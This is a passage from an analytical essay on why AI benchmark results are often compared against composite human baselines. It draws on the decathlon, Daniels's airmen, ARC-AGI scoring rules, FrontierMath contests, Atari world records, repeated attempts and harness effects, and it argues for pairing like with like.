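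*Performance trade-offs in elite swimmers* (2022) found a more specific trade-off, between backstroke and breaststroke. It suggests that the cause might be how swimmers divide their training time between strokes, but differences in body shape and muscle could also explain it. *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, which followed 17,979 American children, similarly argues that the effort children put into particular school subjects shapes their abilities in those subjects. The general model above leaves out these effects because it treats a person's specific abilities as independent of one another.

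### The decathlon

The decathlon allows a direct comparison between a composite human and real all-rounders, because official tables convert each of its ten results into points. Decathlon 2000's *Current WR in each event compared to the best decathlon record* (2026) lists the points that the men's world record in each event would earn:

| Event | World record, points | Best mark in a decathlon, points |
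|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 1,202 | 1,066 |
| Long jump | 1,312 | 1,194 |
| Shot put | 1,323 | 1,048 |
| High jump | 1,244 | 1,071 |
| 400 metres | 1,164 | 1,060 |
| 110 metres hurdles | 1,142 | 1,059 |
| Discus | 1,416 | 1,032 |
| Pole vault | 1,335 | 1,152 |
| Javelin | 1,331 | 1,040 |
| 1,500 metres | 1,218 | 962 |
| Total | 12,687 | 10,684 |

Ten different men hold the world records in the decathlon's ten events. The record for an actual decathlon is 9,126 points, which Kevin Mayer of France set in 2018. The best all-rounder therefore has 72% of the composite's points. This is close to the 0.74 in the model, but the agreement means little, because decathlon points don't measure distance above the human average in SDs.

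Comparing Mayer with specialists is somewhat unfair, because they were fresh for a single event and he had to complete ten in two days. The last column removes most of that unfairness by combining only marks that men set during decathlons. This composite scores 10,684, which is 1,558 points more than Mayer, so about 44% of the full 3,561-point gap remains.

Mayer holds none of the ten best marks in that column, much as the model predicts for the best all-rounder. Half of them belong to men who scored below 7,500 points in the same competition, far behind the best decathletes. Tim Lobinger, for example, cleared 5.76 metres in the pole vault and finished with 7,346 points. But top decathletes sometimes hold best marks too. Damian Warner set the best decathlon mark in the 100 metres on his way to 9,018 points, and he also holds the best mark in the hurdles, another event that rewards sprinting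 speed.

### Daniels's airmen

A composite profile can describe nobody even when none of its values is extreme. In 1950 the United States Air Force measured more than 4,000 of its flying personnel. In *The "Average Man"?*, Daniels (1952) used the data to show engineers why they should not design equipment for a man of average dimensions. He chose ten measurements that matter for clothing, including height, chest, sleeve length and waist. He counted a man as "approximately average" on a measurement if his measurement was within about 0.3 SDs of the mean, which covers roughly the middle 25 to 30% of men.

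Daniels then applied the measurements one after another, keeping only the men who were approximately average on all of them so far. Of the 4,063 men, 1,055 were of average height. Of those, 302 also had an average chest, and 143 of these had average sleeves too. The number then fell to 73, 28, 12, 6, 3 and 2. Neither of the last two men was average on the tenth measurement, so nobody was average on all ten.

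Men would have been eliminated sooner if body measurements did not correlate. If the ten measurements had been unrelated, the shares Daniels reports for each imply that only about 0.05 men would have remained after nine steps, rather than the two who did. Finding one man who passed all ten would then have taken about 350,000 airmen. Even the two men who passed nine steps were not especially average in other respects. Daniels checked 100 measurements of one of them, and only 62 were within the middle 40% of the population.

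His result concerns averages, not maxima, which matters for comparisons with AI. The average man is unusual only in being average on every measurement at once. His aggregate score would be ordinary, with about half of the airmen above him and half below, whereas the composite human normally has a higher aggregate score than any real person. An AI that matched the average man on ten tests would be ordinary overall but unusually consistent across the tests.

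## Benchmarks whose human score comes from several people

Some AI benchmarks take their human baseline from different people on different tasks and report it beside the scores of single AI systems. This is close to judging a decathlete against the world records in all ten events.

On a test of pass-or-fail tasks, each task is a metric with two possible scores. The composite human passes every task that anyone passed, so its average is the share of tasks that at least one person solved, called the union score. Some benchmarks require two people to have solved a task. Like any maximum, a union score tends to rise as more people take the test.

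ARC-AGI-1, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, has two human scores that combine several people's results. Each puzzle gives a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people tried the original private tasks and scored 97% and 98%. Together they solved every task, so their combined score was only two points above the better individual score. In *H-ARC* (2024), a broader group of people tried the public tasks online, with about ten people per task. For 98.8% of the tasks, at least one person found the solution. But the average participant solved only 76% of the tasks in the easier half and 64% in the harder half.

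### Several human scores for ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, came out in 2025 with a "human panel" score of 100%. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC tests, had paid 407 members of the public to try candidate puzzles in 90-minute sessions. The foundation kept a puzzle only if at least two people solved it within two attempts. About nine or ten people tried each puzzle.

The 100% therefore results from how ARC Prize selected the tasks and doesn't measure how well people do on them. The panel would have scored 100% on much harder puzzles too, as long as two people had solved each one. That requirement is fairly easy to meet. If ten people try a task and each has a 20% chance of solving it, at least two will succeed 62% of the time.

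The typical tester did far worse than the panel. ARC Prize puts the average at 60%, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, repeats that figure. It probably comes from the overall success rate in the study. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the benchmark's technical paper, reports that 8,277 of 13,405 attempts at a test grid (62%) succeeded. Many of those grids belonged to tasks that never entered the benchmark.

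A later recalculation used only the 120 "semi-private" tasks, on which ARC Prize scores commercial models. ARC Prize's chart of the results implies that an average of about 4.8 people solved each task. The average success rate was therefore 53% if nine people tried each task, or 48% if ten did. The average for all the test grids in the final benchmark is higher, at 75%, apparently because most of them come from easier training tasks.

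The 53% is the best of these figures for a comparison with AI, because it covers the same tasks the models take. It may still understate what people can do. Testers earned $5 per solved task and had a fixed amount of time, so they could earn more by giving up on a hard puzzle and moving to the next.

None of these figures describes the best tester. The average participant attempted about 33 of the 1,848 candidate grids, so the study can't show whether any one person would have come near 100% on the whole set.

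AI systems roughly matched the 53% in December 2025, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9%. They passed 60% early in 2026, and TAAFT's *ARC-AGI-2*, a page of results, lists GPT-5.5 at 85.0% in April. The best AI was then 25 points ahead of the average tester and 15 points behind the human panel, and both comparisons used the same group of people. A system can at most tie the panel, by solving every task.

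### Eight teams of mathematicians

FrontierMath is a set of 300 difficult mathematics questions. Its human baseline comes from a contest that Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, held at MIT in 2025. About forty strong mathematics students and specialists, divided into eight teams, had 4.5 hours to answer 23 questions. Seven were general, and sixteen were advanced questions in topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. The teams could search the internet and write code, but they could not use generative AI.

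The teams generally solved between three and six questions, with an average of 19%. The composite of all eight teams, which counts every question that at least one team solved, reached eight questions, or about 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, then the leading model on FrontierMath, solved five, or 22%. It beat the average team but solved one fewer than a team at the top of the range and three fewer than the composite. Each of the model's five questions was also solved by at least one team, so the composite dominated the model.

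Epoch AI argues that the average and the union both mislead. No team had specialists in all four advanced fields, so the average understates what a fully staffed team could do. The union gives people eight tries at each question, while the model had one. Epoch AI estimates that a fair human score for the contest falls between the two, at roughly 20 to 30%.

A union of 35% is low for eight teams. If each team had had an independent 19% chance on every question, the union would have been 81%. An average of 19% and a union of 35% mean that, on average, between four and five teams solved each question that any team solved. The teams largely succeeded and failed on the same questions, which keeps a composite's score close to those of the real teams. The AI models' results overlapped too. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five questions as o4-mini-medium, so the two models together did no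 better than either alone.

The contest is a weaker guide to the whole benchmark. Research-level questions made up 70% of the contest but 40% of FrontierMath. When Epoch AI reweighted the results to match FrontierMath's mix, the average team rose to about 30% and the union to 52%. The same adjustment gives o4-mini-medium 37%, but it scored 19% on the full benchmark, so the adjusted human figures are probably too high as well.

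The format may also have lowered people's scores, since they would probably have done better with more time. Contestants who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem, while the model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem.

The choice between the average and the union no longer affects how the leading models compare with humans. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a later set of questions harder than any in the contest.

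### ARC-AGI-3 and the second-best player

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and a short list of available actions, but no instructions, and has to discover the rules and the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report, defines the score by how few actions a player needs. The score counts only actions that affect the game, so an AI can reason between them for any length of time without being marked down.

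ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the human study behind the baseline. In San Francisco, 458 members of the public played games they had never seen, with one attempt at each. They received about $130 per session plus $5 for every game they finished. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people had finished it, so its statement that people can solve 100% of the games again follows from how it selected them.

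Individual results were much more mixed. Across the 25 games that ARC Prize has made public, players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players who tried the game code-named r11l finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried bp35 did.

Under the original scoring rule, the baseline on each level was the second-lowest number of actions that any tester had needed. An AI that completed the level scored

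min(1, baseline ÷ AI's actions)²

and an AI that didn't complete it scored zero. In a game's score, level 1 counted once, level 2 twice, level 3 three times and so on. The final score was the average over all games.

The technical report gives a reason for each part of the scoring. Choosing the second-best player excluded a single outlier but kept the standard high. Squaring the ratio penalized blind trial and error. Capping each level at 100% stopped an AI from making up for failures on other levels by using a glitch to finish one level in two moves.

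The ARC-AGI-3 baseline formula picks a player separately for each level, so the baseline was close to a composite human, and possibly no single player matched it throughout a game. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* instead described the baseline as the second-best of ten players in each environment (game), which would have been one person's run through the whole game. The technical report also tracks a true composite of the fastest run on each level, called the "best first-run playthrough".

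ARC Prize noticed that under the original rule, a tester could beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one and still score below 100% because of a poor result on that level.

Suppose a game has five levels. A tester takes half as many actions as the baseline on each of the first four, then takes 20 actions on the fifth, where the baseline is 16. The first four levels score 100% each, because scores are capped, and the fifth scores (16/20)² = 64%. The first four levels have a combined weight of 10 and the fifth has a weight of 5, so the game score is (10 × 100% + 5 × 64%)/15 = 88%. The second-fastest player on each level sets the baseline, so only the fastest player can beat it. This tester was therefore the fastest on four of the five levels but scored 12 points below the maximum.

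Luck was another problem. On at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and a wrong choice could rule out the shortest solution however well they played afterwards. A baseline near the maximum is therefore sensitive to a few lucky runs.

### The median rule

ARC Prize responded in 2026 by moving the baseline on each level from the second-best player to the median player, and by raising the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%. A high score on one level can now make up for a slightly low score on another, although the score for a whole game still can't exceed 100%.

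ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines the median as the slower of the two middle results when an even number of people finish. The median is therefore the third-fastest result with either four or five finishers.

In one example, ten people try a level and five finish it, in 10, 12, 16, 24 and 30 actions. The baseline is 12 actions under the original rule and 16 under the median rule.

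| AI's actions | Score under the original rule | Score under the median rule |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100% | 115% |
| 12 | 100% | 115% |
| 15 | 64% | 114% |
| 16 | 56% | 100% |
| 24 | 25% | 44% |
| 60 | 4% | 7% |

An AI that plays exactly as well as the median finisher now scores 100% instead of 56%. The change matters much less for an AI that needs many more actions than people do, because its score is close to zero either way.

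The higher cap would also raise the tester's score in the five-level example, to (10 × 115% + 5 × 64%)/15 = 98% with the old baseline. If the baseline on the last level also rose from 16 actions to 18 or more, the tester would reach 100%.

ARC Prize's claim that 100% means an AI matched or beat the median on every level is slightly too strong under the new cap. In a five-level game, a player who earns 115% on the first four levels can take up to about 20% more actions than the median on the last level and still score 100%.

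ARC Prize put the net effect of both changes at only half a percentage point, for both people and AI. AI scores probably changed little because the models of the time completed few levels. The best of them had scored 0.37% at launch, and an unfinished level scores zero under either rule.

### Who counts in the median

A level's baseline excludes people who fail the level, so the "median" player in the example above ranks third of the ten who tried.

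How far this raises the standard depends on the game. All ten players completed the last level of r11l, and the baseline there is the sixth-fastest, which is roughly average. Of the 14 people who started bp35, only two completed the last level, and the baseline is the slower of them, so only one person did better.

It also means that the rule change sometimes had no effect. When two or three people finish a level, the median under ARC Prize's definition is the second-fastest result, which the old rule also used. Two or three people finished the last level, which carries the most weight, in five of the 25 public games.

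Critics had objected that the original rule set a standard most people would fail and presented it as the human level. In one rough estimate, a median person completes 60% of the levels, takes 1.5 times as many actions as the second-best player, and so scores about 0.6 × (1/1.5)² = 27%. Someone who completed 30% of the levels with three times as many actions as the second-best player would score about 3%.

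The median rule answered part of this objection, but critics complained about it too. Test-takers still get zero for whatever they fail, so the average person scores well below 100%. One reading of ARC Prize's charts puts that average between 40% and 80%. Where only two or three people finish, the baseline depends heavily on who happened to take part. Squaring the ratio also makes it hard to distinguish weak systems from very weak ones, and the cap makes it hard to distinguish among strong ones.

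One defence of both versions is that the testers were ordinary people, not specialists, and even their best first attempts took many more actions than the shortest known solutions. Some people also argued that the standard should be demanding, because an AI no better than an average person at a task is of limited use. That is a fair reason to set a high baseline, but not to describe it as typical human performance when more than half of the attempts at the public games failed.

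### GPT-6 Astra against the median

By late 2026 AI had caught up with the baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% on the semi-private games with a standard harness, and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between moves. In a run with the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize concluded that Astra had passed human parity by this measure, but did not claim that it was AGI.

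The article's summary compares Astra with the "median tested human", which the article later explains is the median among players who completed the level. Astra's result is therefore better than the summary suggests, and it is strong evidence that Astra learns these games more efficiently than most people.

It is much weaker evidence about the best players. The score can't show how an AI compares with them, because a level reaches the 115% cap once the AI uses about 7% fewer actions than the median, and using even fewer doesn't raise the score. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ran another model, Claude Opus 5.0, on the 25 public games with a custom harness. The model scored 100 on every game, though it used 20% of the baseline's actions in one and 80% in another.

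Action counts are more informative, but ARC Prize compares Astra's only with the median. In the example level, where the median is 16, an AI that needs 15 actions beats the median but loses to two people, while an AI that needs 8 beats everybody. Astra's average saving was 51.7%, so it probably beat the fastest tester on many levels, but the article doesn't report how many. On the other 4% of levels, the median finisher and everyone faster at least equalled Astra. Astra therefore did not beat the composite, which would require outperforming every tester on every level.

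A full comparison would be easy to make for the public games, because ARC Prize has released step-by-step records of all 342 human runs. Han and colleagues' headline comparison is 17,135 human actions against the model's 7,302. The human total is the sum of the medians from all the levels, so, like Daniels's average airman, it doesn't describe any real player.

Even the fastest tester on each level would be a limited proxy for the best human. Most public games had only 10 to 15 players, all members of the general public on their first attempt. The best of a much larger group would probably need fewer actions, and people who play puzzle games seriously might do better still.

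### Atari's single tester and the world records

Researchers had already found out how much this can matter, on the games of the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s. In 2015 DeepMind showed that a single program, DQN, could learn dozens of these games from the screen image. For comparison it used the average scores of one human expert, and *CALE* (2024) notes that these became the standard scale for the field. A program's score on a game is

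(program − random play) ÷ (tester − random play)

so 0% is as good as random play and 100% is as good as the tester.

*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) replaced the tester's score with the human world record for each of 58 games. On the usual scale, the median record was 4,400% and the mean was 99,300%. Rainbow, one of the best programs of the time, had a median of about 200%. That made it look twice as good as a human expert, but on the typical game it was far below the best human score.

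Scores from *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) show what the change of baseline does to one program, DeepMind's MuZero:

| Game | Random play | Tester | World record | MuZero | Share of tester baseline | Share of record baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0 | 12 | 100 | 100 | 833% | 100% |
| Breakout | 2 | 30 | 864 | 799 | 2,846% | 92% |
| Alien | 228 | 7,128 | 251,916 | 56,835 | 820% | 22% |
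| Demon Attack | 152 | 1,971 | 1,556,345 | 142,509 | 7,826% | 9% |

MuZero easily beats the tester on all four games. Demon Attack is its best game relative to the tester but its worst relative to the records, so the choice of human changes the order of MuZero's results across games.

The list of records describes a composite human, made up of the best score anyone submitted on each game. Record-holders had also often played for several hours, while researchers usually stopped a program after 30 minutes. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore removed the time limit and tested Rainbow-IQN, an improved version of Rainbow. On the median game, its score was still only 3.1% of the way from random play to the record, and it beat the record on 4 of the 58 games. With a five-minute limit it beat none, so time explains part of the gap but not most of it.

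Some of the remaining gap came from how the programs learned. To keep training stable, researchers had limited every reward to between −1 and 1, so a program gained no more from a large reward than from a small one. In Bowling, Rainbow-IQN learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one at a time.

In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the tester on all 57 games in the usual set, after which comparisons with the tester could no longer show which of the best programs was closest to the best human play. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) scored the leading programs against world records. Agent57 beats the record on only three of the first ten games (Alien, Assault and Battle Zone) in an alphabetical table in *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023). The program introduced in that paper beats the record on the same three games after a hundredth of the training.

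The table counts the newer program's score of 999,999 on Asterix as a failure because the record is 1,000,000. Toromanoff and colleagues had already found a bug in the Atari emulator that subtracts a million points when an Asterix player reaches a million, so a nearly perfect program can still appear to fall short of the best human.

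## Individuals, teams, tools and repeated attempts

"The best AI" can also be a composite. Charts of AI progress usually plot the highest score any model has reached on each benchmark, and those scores often come from different models.

### The composite AI

One such chart appears in the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by the Stanford University institute HAI. For each of eleven benchmarks, it shows the score of the year's best model as a percentage of a human baseline. The chart doesn't name the models, but later pages identify some of the leaders as of early 2026. A Gemini model from Google led on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with diagrams and tables. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 led on OSWorld, a set of tasks on a real computer, and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of faults to fix in real software. It was about five points behind the Gemini model on MMMU.

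The human baselines also come from different kinds of people. The report gives the best human expert's score for MMMU (88.6%) and the success rate of computer science students for OSWorld (about 72%). For GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it gives the score of expert validators (81.2%). A model at 100% of the baseline has therefore matched a top expert on MMMU but a group of students on OSWorld.

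Stanford HAI's figures are detailed enough to build a composite AI for five benchmarks of professional work. They cover tax questions, mortgage tax certificates, long credit agreements, the tasks of a junior financial analyst, and court decisions. The scores are percentages:

| | Tax | Mortgages | Credit | Analyst | Court cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.1 | 67.7 | 65.3 | 63.3 | 64.0 | 67.5 |
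| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 68.5 | 67.0 | 60.1 | 62.1 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.8 | 67.1 | 65.9 | 58.5 | 66.0 | 66.7 |
| Composite AI | 77.1 | 69.4 | 68.3 | 63.3 | 73.4 | 70.3 |

Models from four companies hold the five top scores. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads on tax and analyst tasks, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on mortgages, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 on credit agreements and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on court cases. When the five scores are weighted equally, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the best overall score, 2.8 points behind the composite. A model that leads on one task can do poorly on another. Kimi K2.5 is first on credit agreements but last of the 15 listed models on analyst tasks.

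A business could use this composite AI by paying for all four companies' models and sending each job to the model that does it best, if it knew in advance which one that was. It could do much the same with human specialists. But the 70.3% "AI" score on these tests is then the score of a collection of products, and the corresponding human figure would come from a collection of people.

### One try or thirty-two

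A single model can also produce a composite score if it gets several attempts at each task. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) describes 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on 290 FrontierMath questions:

| Runs | Questions solved at least once | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% |
| 2 | 101 | 35% |
| 4 | 114 | 39% |
| 8 | 123 | 43% |
| 16 | 130 | 45% |
| 32 | 134 | 46% |

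The 46% is a union score across attempts instead of people. It is much higher than 29%, the highest score Epoch AI had seen any model achieve in a single run.

Each doubling of the number of GPT-5 runs added less to the share of questions solved at least once than the doubling before, and Epoch AI guesses that this share would level off below 50%. If GPT-5 had an independent 29% chance on every question, the share after 32 runs would be 1 − 0.71³², or practically 100%. As a check, Epoch AI gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each of ten randomly chosen unsolved questions, and the model solved none of them.

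Epoch AI then pooled these runs with 95 others, from several companies' models. Together the 127 runs solved 165 questions, or 57%. This score combines different models and repeated attempts, and it is nearly twice the best single-run score. The models' abilities overlapped heavily. Epoch AI sorted the runs into six groups, and 140 of the 165 questions were each solved by at least two groups. The 32 GPT-5 runs together solved only one question that no other run solved. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such questions, probably because it was the only system in the pool that could search the web.

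Someone who wants to use the model on similar problems should expect it to solve 29% of them. Epoch AI treats the 57% as a sign of what the next models may do reliably, since a model that sometimes finds the right idea is probably close to finding it every time. But a union score depends on somebody being able to recognise the correct answer. FrontierMath has an answer key, but a mathematician working on a new problem does not, and may be little better off with 32 conflicting answers than with one.

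A much stricter rule counts only the questions that a model gets right every time. On a test of financial spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its average score per attempt could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it got the other questions wrong every time, to 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times out of five.

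The number of attempts can decide who wins. This table pairs GPT-5's scores with the reweighted results of Epoch AI's eight human teams, which are probably too high:

| GPT-5 | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run, 29% | Average team, 30% | Roughly level |
| 8 runs, 43% | Union of 8 teams, 52% | People ahead by 9 points |
| 32 runs, 46% | Average team, 30% | GPT-5 ahead by 16 points |
| 1 run, 29% | Union of 8 teams, 52% | People ahead by 23 points |

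Only the first two rows give both sides the same number of attempts. An enthusiast quoting the third row and a sceptic quoting the fourth would both be using correct numbers.

### The software around the model

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that the harness can matter even more than the number of attempts. The model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. According to ARC Prize, the standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model has to write down anything it will need later. The other harness is adapted to the provider. It preserves the model's reasoning and compresses long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

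The two best scores also come from different effort settings, which control how much the model reasons, so the effect of the harness is clearer when the setting is held fixed. The adapted harness raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6% at the maximum setting and from 17.5% to 98.0% at the low one. It was usually cheaper too. Scoring 62.7% cost about $26,100, while scoring 99.9% cost about $18,800.

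A change of harness can also change which model is in the lead:

| Model | Standard harness | With preserved reasoning and compressed history |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 79% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

The July figures come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), gives Fable's score, and Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes ARC Prize's results for GPT-6.2 Astra. In both months, Anthropic's model led on the standard harness and OpenAI's had the highest score overall. Astra's 100% and Fable's 79% are not directly comparable, because Astra had help that Fable did not have.

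François Chollet, quoted by The Decoder, rules out harnesses that were built to solve the benchmark or that include knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings that every customer can use, as long as companies report the settings and the cost, though he concedes that using different settings for different providers raises a problem of parity. An earlier experiment supports his distinction, because its high score apparently came mostly from the skill of the people who wrote the harness. The Decoder reported when ARC-AGI-3 launched that Claude Opus 4.6, using a harness built by hand for one of the benchmark's games, scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

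The adapted harness is arguably the fairer of the two for comparing AI with people, because human testers could remember their own reasoning from one move to the next, while the official harness in July discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness where it could write and run code. In a maze game, Astra built separate programs for navigation, combat and predicting where patrols would move. Human testers had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats that result as the joint performance of a model and its tools.

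Burnell and colleagues favour testing an AI system whole, with its built-in tools, because companies often don't disclose the parts and customers use them together. They acknowledge that the same model then counts as more intelligent when it has a better harness, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Tools can also prevent a test from measuring the intended ability. For example, a history test doesn't measure a system's memory if the system looks up the events on the internet.

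The harness, the model and the number of attempts can all change at once. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and plan with it. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 on all the public games, reran every game on which it scored below 80 with a second model, Claude Fable 5, and kept the higher score, which gave a result of 98.98%. The harness can raise scores greatly, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% with it and 13.33% without it. But the 98.98% combines results from two models and includes a second try at the games where the first model did badly, and the human testers did not get a second try.

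### Why the highest score is usually too high

Rerunning bad results and keeping the better score also favors lucky results, because every test score depends partly on luck. Generative models can give different answers to the same question, and any set of questions suits some models better than others. The model with the highest score is therefore likely to have benefited from luck as well as ability.

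Suppose ten models each have a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, and all of them take a test of 100 questions. The standard deviation of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3/100), or 4.6 percentage points. The best of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 77%. On a new test, the winning model would still score 70% on average. The effect is smaller when one model is much better than the others, because luck then rarely determines which model scores highest.

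Luck tends to cancel out over many benchmarks for a single model, but not for a composite, because the composite takes the highest score on each benchmark, which is often a lucky one. If the same ten models took 20 such tests, each would average close to 70%, while the composite AI would average about 77%. Some of the composite's 2.8-point lead in the table of professional benchmarks is probably due to this kind of luck. The benchmark of court cases has 404 tasks, so a score of about 66% has a standard deviation of at least 2.4 points.

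ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra with the adapted harness at six effort settings, and the scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, with an average of 98.3%. The highest score came from the "high" setting rather than the maximum one, which suggests that chance played some part. OpenAI reported the 99.9% in its launch announcement. Using the highest score instead of the average adds 1.6 points and doesn't change the conclusion.

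Selection is harder to correct for when the losing results stay private. The Arena leaderboard ranks models by people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Singh and colleagues, as summarised by Stanford HAI, argue that a company gains an advantage in the ranking if it can test several variants of a model privately and publish only the best. Even without this advantage, the margins of error of many leading models on the text leaderboard overlap, so the model in first place is often not clearly the best.

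Human records have the same bias. The best of ten testers on an ARC-AGI-3 level was partly lucky, and so was the best of a million exam candidates. Burnell and colleagues mention the option of requiring an AI to reach the highest human score in every faculty, but they object that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The human and AI biases cancel only if both maximums come from a similar number of similarly noisy results. A composite of hundreds of people offers far more chances for a lucky score than a composite of five models. For AI, a simple remedy is to choose the winner with one set of runs and report its score on a fresh set. This works less well for people because they will have had practice by the second test.

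### Pairing like with like

A fair comparison starts from the claim it has to support:

| Claim | Human side | AI side | What must match |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI beats a person | One person, one attempt | One named system, one attempt | Time, tools, instructions and prior practice |
| AI solves more than a panel | Several people, counting tasks that any of them solves | The same number of attempts, by one system or several | The number of attempts and the rule for combining them |
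| AI does an organisation's work | A team with a budget and a deadline | A team of agents (AI systems that act on their own) | The budget, the deadline and any outside help |

In the middle row, the AI side can be either repeated runs of one model or a panel of different models. Repeated runs show how consistent the model is. A panel of different models is closer to a panel of different people, although the overlap in Epoch AI's pool suggests that models differ from each other less than one might expect.

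Time limits can easily lower human scores by a few points. On LongBench v2, a test about long documents, human experts given 15 minutes scored 53.7%, while the best model scored 57.7%, according to Stanford HAI. Experts given an hour might well have outscored the model, but someone who needed an answer in 15 minutes would have been right to prefer the model.

Practice is harder to equalise. ARC Prize's human testers had never seen the games, but a model may have seen a public benchmark's questions during training. Burnell and colleagues therefore want private test questions and an independent check of the results.

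Even comparisons between two AI systems often break these rules. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was 5.5 percentage points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. IBTimes UK notes that Astra ran on "xhigh" effort and Fable on its maximum, and that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks while Fable's covered 113. The nine missing tasks probably don't explain the lead, since full marks on all of them would close the gap only if Fable averaged below about 25% on the other 113. The effort settings matter more for the cost comparison. Mowshowitz writes that on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Fable leads at its maximum setting and ties with its rivals at "xhigh". Testing Fable at its maximum setting therefore makes it look expensive, or better than it otherwise would if cost is ignored.

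An exact match is often impossible, and the differences should then at least be public. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report any differences between the AI's test and the human one. If there is no human baseline, developers should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical, and offer and justify another reference point, such as expert judgement or the scores of earlier models. These demands are modest, but meeting them would let a reader reconstruct most of the pairings above.

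### Can an AI be a crowd?

Someone might object that comparing one AI with one person is unfair to the AI, because a company can run a thousand copies of a model but can't copy a person. On this view, an AI should be compared with a group of people, and a union score over many attempts measures what the AI can do.

According to TechRadar's *'It feels like working with another staff-level engineer'*, an Anthropic engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system. More than 1,000 agents wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days and produced one that worked. A sensible comparison would be with a software company given the same specification, deadline and budget, rather than with a single programmer working for eight days.

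But under this objection, the claim no longer compares individuals. If a thousand agents count as one AI, then a thousand employees count as one human competitor, and the AI has to be better than the best human organisation. That is a higher standard than the best individual on most tasks. An organisation that always gave each task to the member who was best at it would match the composite of its members' best scores, so the composite human is roughly the right standard for a well-run group, although it is an unreasonable one for a person.

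Copies also have the same weaknesses. Eight runs of GPT-5 together solved about 1.4 times as many FrontierMath questions as one run, while eight human teams in Epoch AI's contest together solved about 1.8 times as many as the average team. The contest had only 23 questions, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but one would expect combining results to help more when people have different training. More copies are most useful when the work divides into parts, as with an operating system, or when checking an answer is much easier than finding it, and least useful when the model can't solve the problem at all.

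Running copies of an AI costs money, so one way to choose the size of the human group is to work out how many people the same money would pay. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. At most 110 of the 135 games are semi-private, so GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% cost at least $171 per game, enough to pay 13 people to try each one. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% cost about $4,100 in total, or at least $37 per game, which would pay only two or three people. ARC Prize also prices the electricity equivalent of a tester's brain at 0.6 cents per 90-minute session, and at that price either budget would cover thousands of people per game. Wages are the better measure for an employer choosing between people and an AI. By that measure, the number of people who make a fair match for one AI fell by more than three quarters from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra.

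## Putting different metrics on one scale

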